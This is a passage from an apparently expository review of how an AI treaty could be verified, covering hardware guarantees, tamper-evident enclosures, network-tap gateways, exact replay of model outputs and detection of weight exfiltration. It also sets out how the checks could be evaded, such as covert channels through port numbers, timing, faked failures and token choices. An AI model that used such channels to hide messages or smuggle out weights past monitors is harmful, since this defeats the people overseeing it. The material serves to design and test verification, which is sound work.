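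Proving smaller changes to a finished model is more practical. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the developer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Proving each training step of 2,048 tokens took 17 seconds with the smaller set tested and 31 seconds with a set twice as large. At the faster rate, proving 10,000 steps would take about two days. The Verifier could check the proof of the whole run in less than a fifth of a second. This approach could show that a company had adapted an approved model only with permitted data, but not how it had trained the original.

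In 2025 Harack and colleagues judged zero-knowledge proofs impractical at scale, but added that rapid progress could overturn many of their conclusions. Bing-Jyue Chen, who develops such proofs at the University of Illinois, told the AViD workshop that real-time proofs for leading models were becoming plausible in the coming years. Measurements from later in 2026 support Chen's claim much more for inference than for training.

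Even if proofs took little compute to produce, they would not replace the rest of the Oxford design. A proof shows that a declared calculation happened, but not that the chips did nothing else, so the Verifier would still need compute accounting. Such proofs also protect only the Prover's secrets. To prove how its model answers a dangerous question, the Prover has to run the model on that question, so it has to know the question.

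### Trials of confidential evaluation

In one trial, OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic showed how organisations can inspect a program together and then run it on private data from each of them. The evaluators could test the developer's model without obtaining a copy of it or showing the developer their test. Harack thinks companies and AI safety institutes could use this approach at scale today. It could also give evaluators deeper access, since developers usually only let them ask a model questions and read its answers.

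The trial is good evidence that cooperative partners can exchange results in this way, but weaker evidence that rival governments could, because all three organisations wanted the exchange to work. The protection also depends on trusting the company that designed the chip and manages its secret keys. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current versions offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and are usually impractical for running the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

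A successful test is also of little use if the company then offers customers a different model. Anthropic has publicly committed to developing a prototype that would sign each answer to link it to a particular set of weights. Customers and auditors could then check that an answer came from the model that passed the test. Workshop participants considered this achievable with current methods. It also has commercial value, because it would help a company detect tampering by its own staff.

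### What a verdict gives away

A yes-or-no verdict can convey at most one bit of information, as much as the result of a fair coin toss. If both answers are not equally likely, it conveys less on average:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where *p* is the probability of a yes. If the Verifier is already 99 per cent sure that the Prover will pass, the verdict conveys an average of only 0.08 bits.

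But *n* verdicts can distinguish up to 2ⁿ possibilities. Suppose a company keeps the size of a training run secret, and a rival knows only that it lies between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP. The rival asks whether the run was larger than 10²⁵. If the answer is yes, it asks about 3.2 × 10²⁵, and so on, halving the remaining range of exponents each time. Ten answers narrow that range to 1/1,024 of its original width, so the rival knows the size to within half a per cent. If the treaty allowed only the question about 10²⁵, repeating it would reveal nothing new.

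Verdicts reveal information much too slowly to be used to steal a model. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 100 billion weights contains 1.6 × 10¹² bits. Even with 1,000 one-bit verdicts a day, copying it would take more than four million years. Verdicts can expose short secrets, however, and a single bit can be enough, as with the camouflage test.

A treaty could therefore fix the questions in advance and limit their number. It could also combine 1,000 tests into a single pass or fail, so that the result reveals at most one bit instead of 1,000. But nobody would then know which test the model had failed, so the two sides would need an agreed procedure for investigating further.

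The timing of a verdict can carry information too. If a dishonest testing program could report its verdict at any minute of an hour, the timing could convey almost six more bits. Publishing all verdicts at a fixed time would prevent this.

The Prover can also learn about the test from its verdicts. A developer whose model fails could change it slightly and resubmit it until it passes, without making it safer. If a dangerous model had a 10 per cent chance of passing each time, and the attempts were independent, its chance of passing at least once in ten attempts would be 65 per cent. The Verifier would have to limit the number of attempts or keep writing new questions.

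## Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees and tamper resistance

The Oxford design and the trials of confidential testing both depend on computers that run only approved software. Commercial customers can usually expect this because they trust the firm that designed the chips. Under a treaty, however, a state could order that firm to help it cheat and might also hold the chips for years in buildings it controls.

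Ansari divides potential cheats into three groups. Commercial firms would mostly look for flaws in software. Well-funded groups outside government could also attack some devices physically. States have laboratories that can take apart and alter individual chips, but Ansari considers it implausible that even a state would do this to thousands. The greater danger is a flaw that a state adds during design or manufacture, because every chip in the production run would contain it.

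The tamper resistance needed also depends on whether a state is willing to be caught. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) distinguishes covert violators, who cheat only if they expect to escape notice, from overt violators, who openly break the agreement. Hardware can deter a covert violator just by revealing tampering. An overt violator could assign thousands of experts to defeating the hardware and use any successful attack on all its chips. Hardware meant to keep restricting chips after a state abandons the treaty would have to withstand such an effort.

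### A second processor beside the AI chip

The British research funding agency ARIA commissioned a three-part study of one response to these threats. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), proposes sealing each AI chip in a secure enclosure with a small additional computer, called the guarantee processor. The paper calls the combination a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. All data and instructions entering or leaving the chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can check them against agreed rules and sign a record of the result. A developer could use these records to show, without revealing the exact figure, that training a model took less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The design is "flexible" because governments could change the rules through software updates.

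A flexHEG could report what the AI chip does and leave governments to respond to violations. It could also enforce the rules by stopping the chip from doing forbidden work.

Petrie and Aarne describe how the devices would count the FLOP in a large training run. Each guarantee processor keeps a table of every chip whose work may have influenced the data it holds, with the number of FLOP each has performed. Whenever a chip sends data to another, its guarantee processor attaches the table. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own table and, for those already listed, keeps the higher FLOP count.

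The table prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, chip A would add B's reported 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With the table, chip A has separate entries of 2,000 and 1,000, which add up to the correct 3,000. Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so even a cluster of a million chips needs a table of only 28 megabytes.

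A developer might try to reset the count by exporting a half-trained model and bringing it back disguised as training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors inspect incoming data, or that the devices accept large files only some months after the developer registers their hashes. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a three-month delay, a developer would need ten consecutive runs and more than two years of waiting to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. The delay would also hold up honest developers who wanted to train on recent data.

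Rules about the kind of training are harder to check than rules about its size. The guarantee processor would need a description of the whole computation, including every operation and every transfer of data. The developer's software would declare each operation as it happened, and the guarantee processor would rerun a random sample to check the declarations. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that these records would grow by 10 kilobytes per second for each chip, or a gigabyte per second for 100,000 chips. That is too much for every device to store in full, so the devices would have to divide the analysis. Petrie and Aarne think automating this analysis would be the most significant breakthrough for flexHEGs but needs considerable research.

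The hardware would still be unable to enforce some rules, such as those that depend on a user's intent. An AI system searching a program for security flaws performs the same computation whether its user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

### What a chip's signature proves

The records from a flexHEG are only as good as the signatures on them. To sign a record, a device uses a private key, a secret number stored inside it. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. Some AI chips already use signatures in this way for three security features:

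| Feature | What it shows if it works | What the Verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | The chip started with approved system software | The holder of the key that approves the software |
| Attestation | A genuine chip loaded a particular program | The private keys placed in chips at the factory, and the list of matching public keys |
| Confidential Computing | The program also ran without exposing its data | All of these keys, and the chip's own circuits |

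Suppose China wants to verify work in an American data centre that uses NVIDIA chips. NVIDIA normally decides which system software its chips accept, so the American government could order NVIDIA to approve a version that misreports the work. The chip's attestation report would then contain a different hash, but China would detect the change only if it knew which hash to expect. If the American government had copies of the chips' private keys, it could forge the whole report.

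Baker and colleagues suggest taking the authority to approve software from the company and giving it to the Verifier. The two governments could also work out the expected hashes together by simulating how an untampered chip starts. Neither step verifies the first program that runs when the chip starts, because that program reports on itself and its report could be false. Inspectors may have to take some chips apart and read the memory that holds this program.

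Even a truthful attestation covers only the job it describes. A developer could produce honest records for one job, then run another on software that keeps no records. Baker and colleagues propose an irreversible hardware counter that goes up whenever the chip runs without approved software.

Two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, have been using existing security features to build records of how a model was trained. Such work is difficult to scale. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues reported that Confidential Computing on AI chips did not yet support jobs that use several chips at once, although NVIDIA had indicated that it would add this support. Ansari repeated this a year later, relying on their report. Even with that support, attestation from hardware inside an adversary's data centre would probably not be enough on its own against a state, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*.

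### Comparing a chip with its design

RAND's list includes the problem of checking that a factory made the chip its designers described. FlexHEGs would make this easier by reducing how much inspectors have to examine. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion transistors, and its design is a trade secret. A guarantee processor could be much smaller and slower, and its designers could publish everything about it. They could start from OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip.

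Inspectors would still have to scan a random sample of finished processors layer by layer. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, but Baker and colleagues point out that a laboratory could get results faster by spending more to work on many copies at once, exposing a different layer in each.

This inspection destroys the chips, which limits the size of the sample. A sample of 300 would probably expose a factory that had altered 1 per cent of its chips, and would cost $9 million for H100s at $30,000 each. But if only 320 chips in a million were altered, enough for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, the same sample would have only a 9 per cent chance of including one. Inspectors would therefore also need to watch the factory.

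Neither step would reveal a deliberate flaw in the design. Petrie and Aarne expect that states would want to help design the devices, and that one might propose an enclosure or circuit that it secretly knew how to defeat. They consider such flaws very hard to rule out. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design or program meets its specification, can exclude many errors in a chip's logic, but it helps much less with physical weaknesses that the specification does not mention.

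Petrie and Aarne suggest reducing dependence on any one manufacturer by having three guarantee processors from different makers perform the same check. The device would follow the majority. If the United States, China and a neutral country each supplied one, no single supplier could approve a forbidden job. However, each additional processor gives someone another opportunity to sabotage the AI chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* instead describes network taps that need no processor trusted by both sides.

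### Enclosures

A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it, while a tamper-proof one has to defeat the attempt, usually by detecting it and responding. For example, the walls could contain a fine wire mesh whose electrical properties change if anyone cuts or drills through it. The device would then erase its private keys, so it could no longer sign records, and might also permanently disable the AI chip. A battery would keep the sensors working if someone disconnected the power.

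Physical attacks have defeated the security features of commercial chips. In April 2025, four products from IBM and Private Machines held the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American standard for security devices. Petrie and Aarne knew of no publicly known successful attack on these products, but they think states could probably defeat the best existing protective enclosures. They could not estimate what this would cost per device.

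AI chips are also much harder to enclose than the small security devices that carry this rating. One of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and any opening for air or cooling liquid is a possible way in for an attacker. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path into the enclosure. Alternatively, liquid could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and transfer its heat at the wall.

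Repairs pose another problem, because anyone who opens an enclosure to fix the hardware could also tamper with it. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware caused most of the unexpected ones. If one chip in 20 needed repair each year, a sealed server with eight chips would have a 34 per cent chance of needing repair within a year, and a sealed rack with 72 chips would have a 97 per cent chance. To avoid opening enclosures, operators could include spare chips and leave the broken ones inside. Smaller enclosures would fail less often, but engineers would have to fit them more closely to each type of chip.

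Tamper-evident enclosures avoid some of these difficulties because they do not need a battery or a way to destroy the chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods, such as the seals and cameras that nuclear inspectors use, would take 2 to 10 person-years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes checking chips for tampering as easy if they are good tamper-evident chips to begin with. This may take some work to achieve, since attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals. At the AViD workshop, Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic Institute presented methods that use the physical properties of AI hardware itself to detect tampering by states.

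Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for a treaty. The IAEA tries to ensure that a state's misuse of nuclear material leaves evidence, not to make misuse physically impossible. This argument is strongest for limits on large training runs, because a violator would have to tamper with hundreds or thousands of devices without leaving a trace on any device that inspectors might choose to examine. It is weaker for protecting secrets, since a single compromised device could be enough to steal a model's weights.

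Seals and cameras also work only while inspectors have access. A state that expelled the inspectors could open every enclosure, and only tamper-proof devices would still restrict its chips. Given Petrie and Aarne's doubts about existing enclosures, flexHEGs are much closer to monitoring a state that stays in a treaty than to restraining one that leaves. Even perfect enclosures would not restrain a state forever if it could make AI chips without them.

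### Replacing chips or adding devices

FlexHEG functions could go into new chips, or governments could add them to existing ones. Petrie and Aarne compare four options:

| Option | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Build them into new chips or circuit boards | Best security and access to data | Years of work with chipmakers |
| Add or replace parts in existing servers | Works with chips already in use | Easier to separate from the AI chip |
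| Change the built-in software of existing parts | No new hardware | Relies on the parts' existing security and their makers' help |
| Run checking software on the server's main processor | Fastest to introduce | Cannot stop the owner from running other software |

They estimate that new designs would take one to four years to reach all the leading AI chips. Older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, so the full transition would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. Ansari cites a similar estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread use. Aarne contributed to both estimates, so they are not independent.

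Changing existing servers might take two to four years if the new parts fit easily. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising part to replace. It carries traffic between the AI chips in a server and the rest of the data centre, and it can read the chips' memory. Amazon already uses network cards of its own design to keep cloud customers' work separate. But a network card does not carry the faster traffic between neighbouring chips, and a state might be able to falsify what the card reads from memory.

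Added parts therefore make sense for a treaty that has to start within a few years, and built-in ones for the generation of chips after that. Waiting for new chips would leave millions of existing ones unmonitored. With either option, governments would have to keep the burden on developers small. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept additional costs of 1 to 2 per cent in normal circumstances, 5 per cent if regulations required it, and 20 per cent with high-level political support. Encrypting all the traffic between neighbouring H100s would use the equivalent of about 3 per cent of the chips' computing power, although specialised circuits could do this work.

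Petrie and Aarne divide the remaining research into four projects: a tamper-evident enclosure, a guarantee processor, accurate records of computation, and automatic checks of those records. Their estimates add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, and they suggest a budget of $10 million to $100 million. They hoped to have flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030.

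The published evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests this date was too optimistic. Petrie and Aarne mention one flexHEG prototype, which measures an AI chip's power use from outside, a much simpler task than examining the chip's data. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls flexHEGs "conceptual" and recommends developing simpler measures in parallel, such as licences that chips need in order to keep working.

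In April 2026 Ansari classified 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness. Some appear in more than one category, because a basic version may exist long before one that could withstand a state. These are some of the ratings:

| Readiness | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Working systems or prototypes exist | Cloud companies' usage records, rough power monitoring, physical inspections, export controls |
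| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Commercial attestation, chip registers, location checks by software |
| Requires research and development | Plausible, but no working prototype | FlexHEG records, FLOP counters in chips, attestation that can withstand states, hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | No clear way to build it | Joint approval of training runs by several parties, bandwidth limits built into chips |

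The mechanisms that already work mostly help governments monitor companies that cooperate, or control what those companies can buy. Physical inspection is the main exception. Ansari based the ratings on published research, so they may not reflect confidential work by companies and governments. When sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. Some ratings differ from earlier judgements, such as the medium rating Scher and Thiergart gave to bandwidth limits built into chips.

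### Updates and the fear of a remote switch

Governments would have to update the guarantee processors to repair security flaws and change outdated rules. But anyone who controlled the updates could remove a rule, spy on the Prover or shut down its chips. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that the devices accept an update only if enough of the parties have signed it. If there are *n* parties and an update needs *k* signatures, any *k* parties can impose it and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block it. If two governments must both sign, neither could change the rules alone, but either could block an urgent repair. If four of five governments must sign, any two could block it.

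A Prover could also avoid new rules by refusing to install an update. To prevent this, Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor could stop its AI chip unless the processor was updated regularly, for example every three months. A government could then disable its rival's chips by refusing to sign updates. If both countries depended on the same updates, its own chips would stop too, but a country with many older chips that lacked these devices might accept that.

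The third part of the study, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), considers longer deadlines when the parties disagree and a basic set of rules that would serve as a fallback and a "bill of rights" for chip owners. Under such rules, a chip might keep running at reduced speed whatever the other parties did. A high permitted speed would let a violator ignore later rules with little consequence, while a very low one would give the owner little protection. The parties also could not fix a security flaw in the fallback rules without the owner's cooperation.

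Many governments would regard any such system as a remote switch under foreign control. Ansari considers this political objection more serious than the technical ones, and notes that the IAEA works with states' consent and has no power to disable nuclear facilities remotely. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system for controlling chips could be badly abused. They would keep the mechanism that responds to tampering separate from the guarantee processor, so that no outside message could trigger it. They would also require several major states to approve every rule.

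Requiring several parties' consent prevents one government from acting alone, but it does not protect a state from a coalition that holds enough signatures. The approach is also untested. Ansari rates joint control of training runs as speculative and found no prototype. Designers have not settled who should hold the keys, how the parties should be chosen, or what should happen when one fails to respond.

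Baker and colleagues describe a way to keep some of the benefits without letting the Verifier disable the Prover's chips. The Prover would issue licences to its own chips from a small set of machines, and the Verifier would monitor all communication with those machines. The Verifier would learn about every licence but could not refuse one. An undeclared data centre would then either have to request licences, which would reveal it to the Verifier, or stop working.

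FlexHEGs that only report would give other states little new power over the Prover. But if all of a chip's traffic must pass through the guarantee processor, the processor could also block that traffic, and this might take only a software update. A state worried about its chips being disabled remotely would have more reason to accept a device that can only copy the traffic.

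## Network taps and recomputation

In 2026, many researchers turned to a design that also starts with a device that can only copy traffic. The design needs no new AI chips. The Prover declares its workloads, and network taps added to its existing data centre compute hashes of the data passing over the cables. Later, a small, closely guarded cluster repeats a random sample of the declared work and checks that the results match.

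Naci Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, proposes a complete system for verification. Cankaya assumes that both sides are states with the best hackers in the world, and that the Prover will cheat only if it expects to go undetected. The equipment should take weeks or months to install and cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent. Cankaya asks readers to point out mistakes in the draft.

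### One request from tap to verdict

Suppose a user asks an AI service to summarise a contract. In Cankaya's design, the request goes through these steps:

1. The request enters a pod of a few hundred AI chips over a cable with a tap on it. The pod holds a complete copy of the model and computes the summary. The summary leaves over the same cable, mixed with other users' answers, file transfers and maintenance commands.
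2. The tap hashes this traffic in groups of network packets, without working out where one file ends and the next begins.
3. The hashes travel to the Verifier over an optical fibre, and a splitter gives the Prover an identical copy. The Prover computes the same hashes from its own record of the traffic, which confirms that the tap sent nothing else.
4. The Prover stores the request and the summary. It also keeps a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which piece of work.
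5. Months later, the Verifier happens to choose these hashes at random and sends its choice to the auditing cluster over a one-way link.
6. The Prover gives the cluster the stored data and the details needed to repeat the work. The cluster has at least three separate groups of computers, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party. Each group checks the data against the hashes, runs the model on the contract again and compares the summaries.
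7. Each group then tests whether the work obeyed the treaty, for example whether the model was on an approved list. If the groups agree, both governments receive the result, which may contain little more than the hashes that were checked.

Repeating the Prover's computation quickly takes powerful AI chips, which neither side can fully trust. Cankaya proposes giving these chips only the inputs. A much simpler computer would hold the Prover's claimed result and compare it with the chips' output, so a compromised chip could not return the expected answer without doing the calculation.

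Cankaya's cluster would stand inside the Prover's own facility, while the Oxford researchers' second data centre could be in a neutral country. Cankaya's cluster may fill as few as three server racks, and secret data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. But the Verifier has to rely more on guards, inspections and comparisons between the three groups of computers.

If the Prover cannot produce data that match a hash, it has clearly failed the check. But if the repeated run gives a different summary, the Prover may have lied or a machine may have malfunctioned. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day. At a million checks a day, an innocent error in one of every 100,000 would cause ten disputes daily. The two governments would need an agreed way to investigate these disputes, which the draft leaves open.

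### A gateway on the link to the outside world

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya and four co-authors, first version April 2026) gives a detailed design for the taps and places them on the link between a data centre and the outside world. A violator usually needs to get the results of forbidden work out of the building, and this link carries requests and answers in a form that an auditor can interpret. It is also slower than the connections inside. A typical link carries 100 gigabits (12.5 gigabytes) per second, while neighbouring AI chips exchange around a terabyte per second.

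This placement makes the results of undeclared work hard to remove, but it does not stop the Prover from doing the work, and a result may be as short as a yes or no. The Verifier therefore also needs some way to measure how busy the chips are.

The gateway combines passive and active devices. A passive tap splits the light in an optical fibre so that a second device receives a copy of the traffic. The simplest kind is made of fused glass fibres, which inspectors can examine under a microscope. Passive taps alone would leave the Prover many ways to hide a message in the traffic. For example, a computer that opens a network connection chooses a port number, much like an extension on a telephone line. By opening 1,000 connections a second and choosing between two port numbers each time, the Prover can send about 10 megabytes of hidden data a day. It can also encode messages by varying the gaps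 between packets.

The gateway's active part, called a warden, receives each packet and sends out a cleaned version. It replaces freely chosen values with random ones, sets unused bits to zero and releases the packets on a fixed schedule. If either side chose the random values, it could use them to send hidden messages. Each side's device therefore commits to a number before either reveals one, and the gateway combines the two. Both sides use passive splitters to check that the warden applied the result. Similarly, the Prover controls a device that evens out the timing of the hashes, and the Verifier checks that the device has not changed the hashes, so the gateway needs no processor that both sides trust.

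Hashes can reveal secrets if they cover too little data. A language model may have a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered a single token and otherwise predictable data, the Verifier could hash all 200,000 possibilities and use the results to recover the model's answers token by token. The gateway's designers recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time or computing each hash over many packets.

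The Prover has to keep the data behind the hashes for as long as the treaty requires. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that 100,000 chips that together produce 200 million tokens a second would generate up to 1,260 petabytes of this data a year. Hard drives to store it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the data centre's cost. Most of the data is repeated formatting around each token, so compression could greatly reduce the volume.

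Nobody had built the complete gateway when the paper appeared. The designers ran a Python simulation at about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a single 100-gigabit link. The individual parts are more developed. Stock exchanges already use fast network taps to record trades, and researchers at Rice University built a warden from a programmable network switch that could handle 100 gigabits per second. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports hashing benchmarks on ordinary processors and on specialised network processors. The gateway's designers think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

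After that, specialists would have to attack the device. Engineers would also need to find out what traffic crosses these links, because the cost estimates assume it is at most 100 times the user traffic. Nobody has yet designed an alarm channel that reports when the two sides' devices disagree and that a state could not suppress. The scheme also assumes that data can leave only through the gateway, but the Prover controls the building and might send signals by radio, through the power lines or as heat.

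Some hidden messages would get past the gateway. For example, the Prover could fake hardware failures and encode a message in the points where answers break off. A cluster of 200,000 chips might plausibly have 96 failures a day, and each could carry up to 13 bits, or about 1,200 bits a day in total. The model's answers can carry far more, because two honest runs may produce different text.

### Why the same question gets different answers

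*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers gave the language model Qwen3-235B the same input 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, even though they had turned off random sampling so that the model always selected the highest-scoring token.

Rounding causes most of these differences, as it does in training. AI chips add up thousands of products for each number they calculate, and the order of addition can change the result. In a 16-bit format, for example, 65,504, −65,504 and 1 can add up to either 1 or 0. When two tokens have almost the same score, a small rounding difference can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

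The order of additions depends partly on the chip and partly on the software. The AI circuits in NVIDIA's A100 add eight products at a time, while other designs group them differently. The software divides large sums among parallel units. AI services process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software may divide the sums differently when the batch size changes. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the service is.

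The order of additions usually stays the same if the chip, the software and the batch size do. The exception is atomic addition, in which parallel units add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish, so the order can change from one run to the next.

### Exact replay

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) tested how closely a Verifier can reproduce results by recording these conditions. The experiments used two common programs for running language models, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, without modifying them or turning on settings that slow them down. On each of seven NVIDIA products, ten runs under fixed conditions gave results identical to the last bit. Results also matched between two versions of the A100, and between the H100 and the newer H200, but they differed between chips with different arithmetic circuits.

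The exceptions came from atomic additions. Kimi-K2-Thinking, a large Chinese model, gave varying results because of the routine that unpacks its compressed weights. A version of the smaller Qwen3-8B had the same problem with one such routine but not with another.

To repeat a calculation exactly, the Verifier needs five records:

- the model of chip;
- the exact weights, in the number format used to run them;
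- how the Prover divided the model among its chips;
- the versions of all the software, including any custom routines;
- the batch size at every step.

The first four rarely change while a service is running, and the batch size is a single number per step. If the service chooses tokens at random, the Verifier also needs the random seed and the sampling settings.

The Verifier does not need the same chips. Khattak and Mikaitis, and separately Xie and colleagues, had modelled how the chips' matrix circuits add and round numbers. Cankaya built on their models, adding the other operations in a language model, to write a program that runs entirely on ordinary processors. The program reproduced individual parts of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, as computed on the A100, H100, L40 and L40S. In one test on the A100, it matched all 71 million intermediate values that Cankaya compared. It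 also reproduced a complete pass through the model's 36 layers.

This is strong evidence that exact replay can work, but only in a narrow set of cases. On the H100, NVIDIA's software sometimes used an unpublished routine for short texts, and when it did, about 38 per cent of the values at one stage were wrong. The program does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights. Most leading models use this design, though Cankaya expects supporting it to require no new kinds of arithmetic. The tests included only NVIDIA chips, while a treaty with China would have to cover Huawei's.

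Checking a sample would be cheap. Cankaya considers a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token and a sample of 3,200 requests, each with 6,000 tokens of input and output. At two operations per weight and token, the replay takes

2 × 10¹¹ × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Three high-end server processors could do this in a day. Imitating the chips' rounding would take at least ten times as much work, so the Verifier would need about 30 processors. By the same sampling arithmetic as for Shavit's inspections, the check would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing a Prover who misreported 0.1 per cent of its records. Longer texts and larger samples quickly increase the computation required. For 32,000 requests of 100,000 tokens each, the Verifier would need thousands of processors, or AI chips of its own.

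Exact replay may also reveal work that the Prover did not declare. If a Prover declares batches of eight requests but secretly adds a ninth, the rounding in the other eight answers may change. The extra request could still go undetected, because neighbouring batch sizes sometimes gave identical results, and batch size made no difference when the software was reading inputs of more than about 4,000 tokens.

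Some developers are removing this clue for their own reasons. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published software that gives the same answer whatever the batch size. This makes replays easier because the Verifier no longer needs to know the batch size, but it also means the Verifier can't use the answers to detect extra requests. Cankaya suggests that a treaty could require software whose rounding depends on the batch size. Companies that want repeatable results might object.

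### Allowing for small differences

Karvonen and colleagues instead checked whether a discrepancy is too large for rounding to explain. They had commercial customers in mind. Some companies' versions of the Kimi K2 model matched a reference version only 61 to 72 per cent of the time in a rough test of how the model used software tools, and customers had no easy way to find out why.

Their main method, Token-DiFR, uses the way most services choose tokens at random. The software adds a random number to each token's score and selects the token with the highest total. If the Verifier knows the seed, it can generate the same random numbers. It then calculates the gap between the token it would have chosen, *v*, and the token in the Prover's answer, *p*:

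δ = (ℓᵥ + T·gᵥ) − (ℓₚ + T·gₚ).

Here ℓ is the model's score for a token, *g* is the random number, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice. If both sides choose the same token, δ is zero. If the Verifier's totals are 12.31 for "contract" and 12.30 for "agreement", and the Prover's answer contains "agreement", the gap is 0.01. Rounding could explain a gap that small, but a gap of 3 would be suspicious.

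The Verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs, in which more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. They allowed at most 1 per cent of honest batches of tokens to raise an alarm, and scored each test from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. Token-DiFR scored above 0.999 after 300 tokens when the provider had secretly compressed the weights to 4 bits each. When the provider compressed only the model's working memory, to 8 bits, detection was harder and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

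The method also resisted a trick that defeated a simpler test. The simpler test checks only whether the model assigns high probability to the answer's tokens, so a cheater can use a model that needs less compute and adjust its temperature until the average probability looks right. The method uses a known seed, so almost always only one token is correct, which leaves little room for such adjustments.

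A variant called Activation-DiFR compares short fingerprints of the model's internal values and detected 4-bit compression after only two tokens. But it checks a weaker claim, because a Prover could write any text, run the correct model over it and produce valid fingerprints, even though the model didn't generate that text. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend using both methods when a check has to be especially reliable.

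Token-DiFR works less well when the Verifier has to accept results from several kinds of chip. The standard version could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 in the largest model tested when both A100s and H200s were allowed, although a different way of combining the gaps restored good performance. Karvonen and colleagues have not tested the method on speculative decoding, a common technique in which a smaller model drafts tokens for the larger one to check.

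The choice between exact and approximate checks for a treaty depends largely on what the Prover might hide. Cankaya repeated work from an A100 on an H100 and compared the effect of various changes with the ordinary difference between the two chips. Using another number format for the weights had an effect up to 27 times as large as that difference, so an approximate check would find it. Changing the batch size had an effect only 1.08 times as large, so an approximate check would miss the extra request in the earlier example.

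False alarms also matter, because a 1 per cent rate would lead to about ten false accusations in 1,000 checks of honest batches. Exact replay would cause none if the records were complete, but one wrong version number could make an honest Prover fail every check. A Verifier might therefore begin with approximate checks and tighten them as both sides learn to keep accurate records.

### Weights hidden in answers

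Any freedom in choosing words can be used to send a hidden message. If two tokens are both acceptable, choosing the first could stand for 0 and choosing the second for 1. An accomplice posing as a customer could collect enough answers to reassemble a model's weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), by Roy Rinberg and colleagues, proposes to detect this by replaying answers with a known seed, as in Token-DiFR. The paper addresses a hacker who has taken over a company's servers, but under a treaty the Prover itself might use the same method to remove a forbidden model's weights from a monitored data centre.

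For a model with a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, each token could in theory carry log₂(152,000) ≈ 17 bits. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* reports that Rinberg and colleagues' check reduced this by a factor of more than 200, to about 0.1 bits, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent. But a very large service produces a great many tokens. If 200,000 chips each generated 2,000 tokens a second, the remaining capacity would be

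200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second.

An attacker who controls every answer from a fully used cluster could steal a one-terabyte model in about 2.3 days, compared with about 20 minutes at the theoretical maximum. With control of only 1 per cent of the answers, the theft would take about 230 days.

Delayed detection is more useful against a hacker than against a state. A company that notices suspicious answers after a day can shut down the server and keep most of the weights safe. But a Prover that controls the whole data centre can be patient, and may only want to send out something much smaller than a model. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (October 2026) applies anytime-valid statistics to the problem, which let a Verifier check the evidence as often as it likes without increasing the risk of a false alarm.

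*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* builds a verification system around this quantity. The Verifier asks the Prover to show that a permitted calculation predicts a randomly chosen output well. The better the prediction, the less room the output has for hidden results. In the limiting case, exact replay, the permitted calculation predicts every token, so the answers themselves have no room for hidden results.

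### From inference to training

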